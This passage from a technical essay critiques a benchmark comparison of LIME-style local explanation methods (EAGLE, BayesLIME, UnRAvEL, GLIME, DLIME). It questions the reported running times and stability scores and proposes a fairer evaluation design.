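EAGLE took about 70 times as long as LIME on COMPAS. LIME's time rose by only 0.085 seconds between 50 and 500 queries, or about 0.2 milliseconds per query. LIME could therefore make roughly 43,000 queries in the 8.2 seconds that EAGLE needs for 500. Chugh and colleagues didn't compare stability at equal running time, and LIME might well be more stable in that comparison when the black box is this fast.

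Selecting queries makes more sense when each query is slow or costs money. If LIME needed 1,000 queries to match EAGLE's 500, EAGLE would save time only when a query took longer than about 16 milliseconds.

The times also depend heavily on the code. BayesLIME and EAGLE do almost the same arithmetic in each round, yet BayesLIME took nearly twice as long as EAGLE on COMPAS and five times as long on both image datasets. With the same number of queries, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds on COMPAS and 0.7 seconds on MNIST.

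UnRAvEL's running time also rose less than expected, from 68 seconds for 50 queries to 102 seconds for 500. The published algorithm refits the Gaussian process and searches the box again after every query, so ten times as many queries should take at least ten times as long. Perhaps the program chose only some of the 500 samples adaptively, which could also have affected its stability.

### Why UnRAvEL did so much worse than before

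UnRAvEL was the least stable method on both image datasets and the second least stable on all four tabular ones. Saini and Prasad had found it more stable than LIME on every classification dataset in their own tests.

Both papers used the Adult income data. With 100 queries, Saini and Prasad's distances convert to similarity scores of 0.71 for the Matérn version of UnRAvEL and 0.48 for LIME. With 500 queries, Chugh and colleagues got 0.28 for UnRAvEL and 0.67 for LIME. More queries should make both methods more stable, so they may explain LIME's higher score but not UnRAvEL's lower one. Unfamiliarity with UnRAvEL is also an unlikely explanation, because Prasad is an author of both papers.

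The choice of black box is a more plausible explanation. Saini and Prasad used a support vector classifier, whose output usually changes smoothly, whereas a random forest's output changes in jumps. UnRAvEL samples close to the instance. If the black box is smooth, halving the samples' distance roughly halves the error in the slope, as calculated earlier. If the output jumps up and down at random in many small steps, halving the distance only reduces the misfit to about 70% of what it was, so the error in the slope rises by about 40%. Saini and Prasad's results fit this explanation, since the Matérn version had little or no advantage over LIME on the two datasets where they explained tree ensembles.

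That explanation is incomplete, because UnRAvEL also scored 0.148 on MNIST, slightly below chance, where the black box was a neural network. The settings may also have mattered. The EAGLE paper doesn't specify which covariance function UnRAvEL used, or whether its importance scores came from the length-scales or from a linear fit to the samples. Length-scales are noisy, so rankings based on them could vary greatly from run to run.

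Saini and Prasad published their code, so anyone could run it on the Adult income dataset with both black boxes, at 100 and 500 queries, to measure how much each change matters.

### Why GLIME fell below LIME

The purpose of GLIME is to make explanations more stable, yet it scored below LIME on all four tabular datasets and on MNIST.

The kernel width partly explains why GLIME did worse than LIME in the EAGLE experiments. Tan and colleagues found that LIME is unstable mainly when the kernel is narrow, but the experiments used LIME's wide default, which is 2.8 for 14 features. At that width nearly all of LIME's samples carry substantial weight, so GLIME has little to improve. GLIME-Binomial should still roughly tie with LIME, however, so a clear loss suggests that the experiments used a variant with a different neighbourhood.

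The EAGLE paper doesn't name the GLIME variant. It describes GLIME as a method that preserves dependencies between features, which fits none of the four versions that Tan and colleagues tested. Tan and colleagues mention correlated sampling only as something their framework would allow. They tested only images and text, and left tabular data as a likely extension.

If the program drew its samples from a small region around the instance, the forests' jumps would have hurt GLIME in the same way as UnRAvEL. The ABLE experiments give this some support, since their black boxes were neural networks and GLIME was slightly more stable than LIME. However, that test added noise to the instance. On MNIST, again an exception, GLIME's scores had a standard deviation of 0.290 across images, far more than any other method's, so it must have been very stable on some digits and very unstable on others.

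### A deterministic method that scored like a random one

The DLIME results are the hardest to accept. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, set out to remove LIME's randomness by replacing the perturbations with real data:

1. Group the training data into clusters by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
2. Find the training rows nearest to the instance and take the cluster to which most of them belong.
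3. Fit a linear regression to all the rows in that cluster. Its coefficients are the explanation.

With the same training data and settings, every run gives the same explanation, so the Jaccard similarity between runs should be 1, but Chugh and colleagues report scores from 0.121 to 0.409.

On Magic, DLIME scored 0.352, against a chance level of 0.350. The standard deviation across instances, 0.026, is also about what nine or ten runs of random choices would produce. On Adult income, DLIME scored below the chance level for 14 features. That could happen if the program split each categorical feature into several columns, which would lower the chance level.

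This test evidently didn't use the original DLIME. The running time roughly doubled between 50 and 500 samples, but the original has no sample budget because it uses every row in the cluster. Chugh and colleagues also describe DLIME as generating perturbations from clusters. Random draws from one cluster would explain a score below 1 but hardly one at chance level, because 500 samples are usually enough to identify at least the strongest features. Either the program has a bug or something else must have changed between runs, such as the clusters or the training data. These scores therefore aren't evidence against DLIME as Zafar and Khan designed it.

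The EAGLE paper doesn't report the number of reruns or link to its code, so readers can't resolve any of these conflicts from the paper alone. The conflicts make the table unreliable evidence of how UnRAvEL, GLIME and DLIME perform when run as published, but they don't directly undermine the comparison between EAGLE and BayesLIME, which share a surrogate and most settings.

### Stable but wrong, and accurate but unstable

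The original DLIME also shows that explanations can be perfectly stable without being faithful to the black box. Instances in the same cluster get much the same explanation, and identical ones when the program assigns them to that cluster. If toy instances at (0, 0) and (1.4, 0) shared a cluster, they would get the same coefficient for $u_1$, although the black box's slope is 0.09 at one and 0.50 at the other. Tan and colleagues object that DLIME may not approximate the black box well locally, and Saini and Prasad point out that uneven cluster sizes reduce its fidelity.

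A method can also be stable because it makes the same error every time. The design from the section on selection, for example, divides its queries among $(\pm1.5,0)$ and $(0,\pm1.5)$. With 500 queries and LIME's penalty, it gives $u_1$ a coefficient of 0.165 in every run, while the target for random samples is 0.140. Random sampling with 500 queries gives a different coefficient each time, but its typical error is about 0.005. The fixed design would score better on a test of stability, even though its error is about five times as large.

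Ties can inflate the score too. If all of a surrogate's coefficients are zero, a typical sorting routine will return the same five features every time. GLIME's 0.920 on ImageNet is worth checking for this, given the earlier doubts about GLIME-Binomial's near-perfect scores at narrow widths. The check would be whether the coefficients of the top five patches are clearly larger than the rest.

An accurate method, on the other hand, can lose points merely because two features tie. Suppose the fifth and sixth most important features have exactly the same effect. An unbiased method would pick each of them as the fifth feature about half the time. Half the pairs of runs would then agree completely and the other half would share four of their five features, for an average similarity of 0.83. EAGLE's score on Adult income is close to this, so it is compatible with coefficients that are almost exactly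 right.

Comparing explanations of different instances would help interpret the scores. If LIME's top five features agree as much between two applicants as between two runs for the same applicant, its stability mostly reflects features that matter across the whole dataset. This is plausible with LIME's wide default kernel.

### Fidelity with equal numbers of queries

In their 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues call for a systematic evaluation of LIME's variants. They also note that instability can come from the sampling, the perturbation process or the black box itself, and that a user can't tell which.

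The independent study of network intrusions mentioned in the previous section, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene's *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, did vary the sampling and the surrogate separately. It tested three surrogates (ridge regression, a decision tree and a random forest) with each of five perturbation distributions, and gave every combination the same budget of 5,000 samples and 30 runs.

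Fidelity depended heavily on the surrogate. With Gaussian sampling around XGBoost, a boosted-tree ensemble used as a black box, ridge regression had an $R^2$ of 0.047, while a decision tree reached about 1.000. The choice of distribution mattered more for stability, where Pareto and Beta sampling usually did best. With Pareto samples, a decision-tree surrogate for a nearest-neighbour classifier reached a top-ten Jaccard similarity of 0.99.

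When a decision tree surrogate explained another decision tree under Gaussian sampling, $R^2$ was again about 1.000, but agreement between runs on the top ten features was only 0.71. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the outputs almost perfectly while the list of features that a user sees changes from run to run. This can happen, for example, when several features carry similar information, because different trees can then make the same predictions from different features.

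The fidelity scores need caution because the study describes calculating $R^2$ on the perturbed samples, which a deep tree can memorise. The study also explained only three instances, one each from the most common, second most common and rarest classes. It fixed all five distributions in advance, so the results don't show whether BayesLIME, UnRAvEL or EAGLE chooses better samples than chance.

### A test that would separate the samples from the surrogate

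A fair test of sample selection would hold everything else constant. It could work like this:

1. Choose a neighbourhood and weighting, and estimate the target coefficients from a very large random sample, say a million queries.
2. Let each method choose its samples, then pass the samples and the black box's answers to the same surrogate, with the same penalty and feature coding.
3. Give every method the same number of queries, including those for seeds, discarded candidates, boundary searches and failed attacks.
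4. Repeat each run many times with new random numbers, and measure the average error in the coefficients separately from their spread, because selection can reduce one and increase the other.
5. Test every fitted surrogate on the same fresh points from the chosen neighbourhood, as Shrestha and colleagues did.

Counting all the queries would mainly affect US-LIME and Local Surrogate. Methods that use gradients, such as most versions of ABLE, would need a separate category because a gradient provides more information than a single output.

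The instances should lie at several distances from the decision boundary. In the toy example, the LIME-style target for $u_1$ is 0.36 for an instance on the boundary, 0.14 for one 1.5 units away and 0.013 for one three units away. Local Surrogate would give about 0.49 in all three cases. Its error against LIME's target would therefore grow from 0.13 to 0.48, even though it would be working as designed. The test should include a second target, centred on the nearest boundary point, and report each method's results on both.

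Testing the methods on different black boxes can isolate particular causes of differences in their results. With a linear black box, every method should recover the same coefficients, so any disagreement points to a problem in the code or the feature coding. A smooth curved function would reveal bias from sample selection, and a random forest would show whether sampling close to the instance makes the coefficients less reliable.

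The test should include random sampling twice, once from the stated neighbourhood and once with a spread tuned for precision. It would also need more than 50 instances. About 150 per dataset would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between Tilia and EAGLE on COMPAS, and fewer would be enough if experimenters compared the methods instance by instance.
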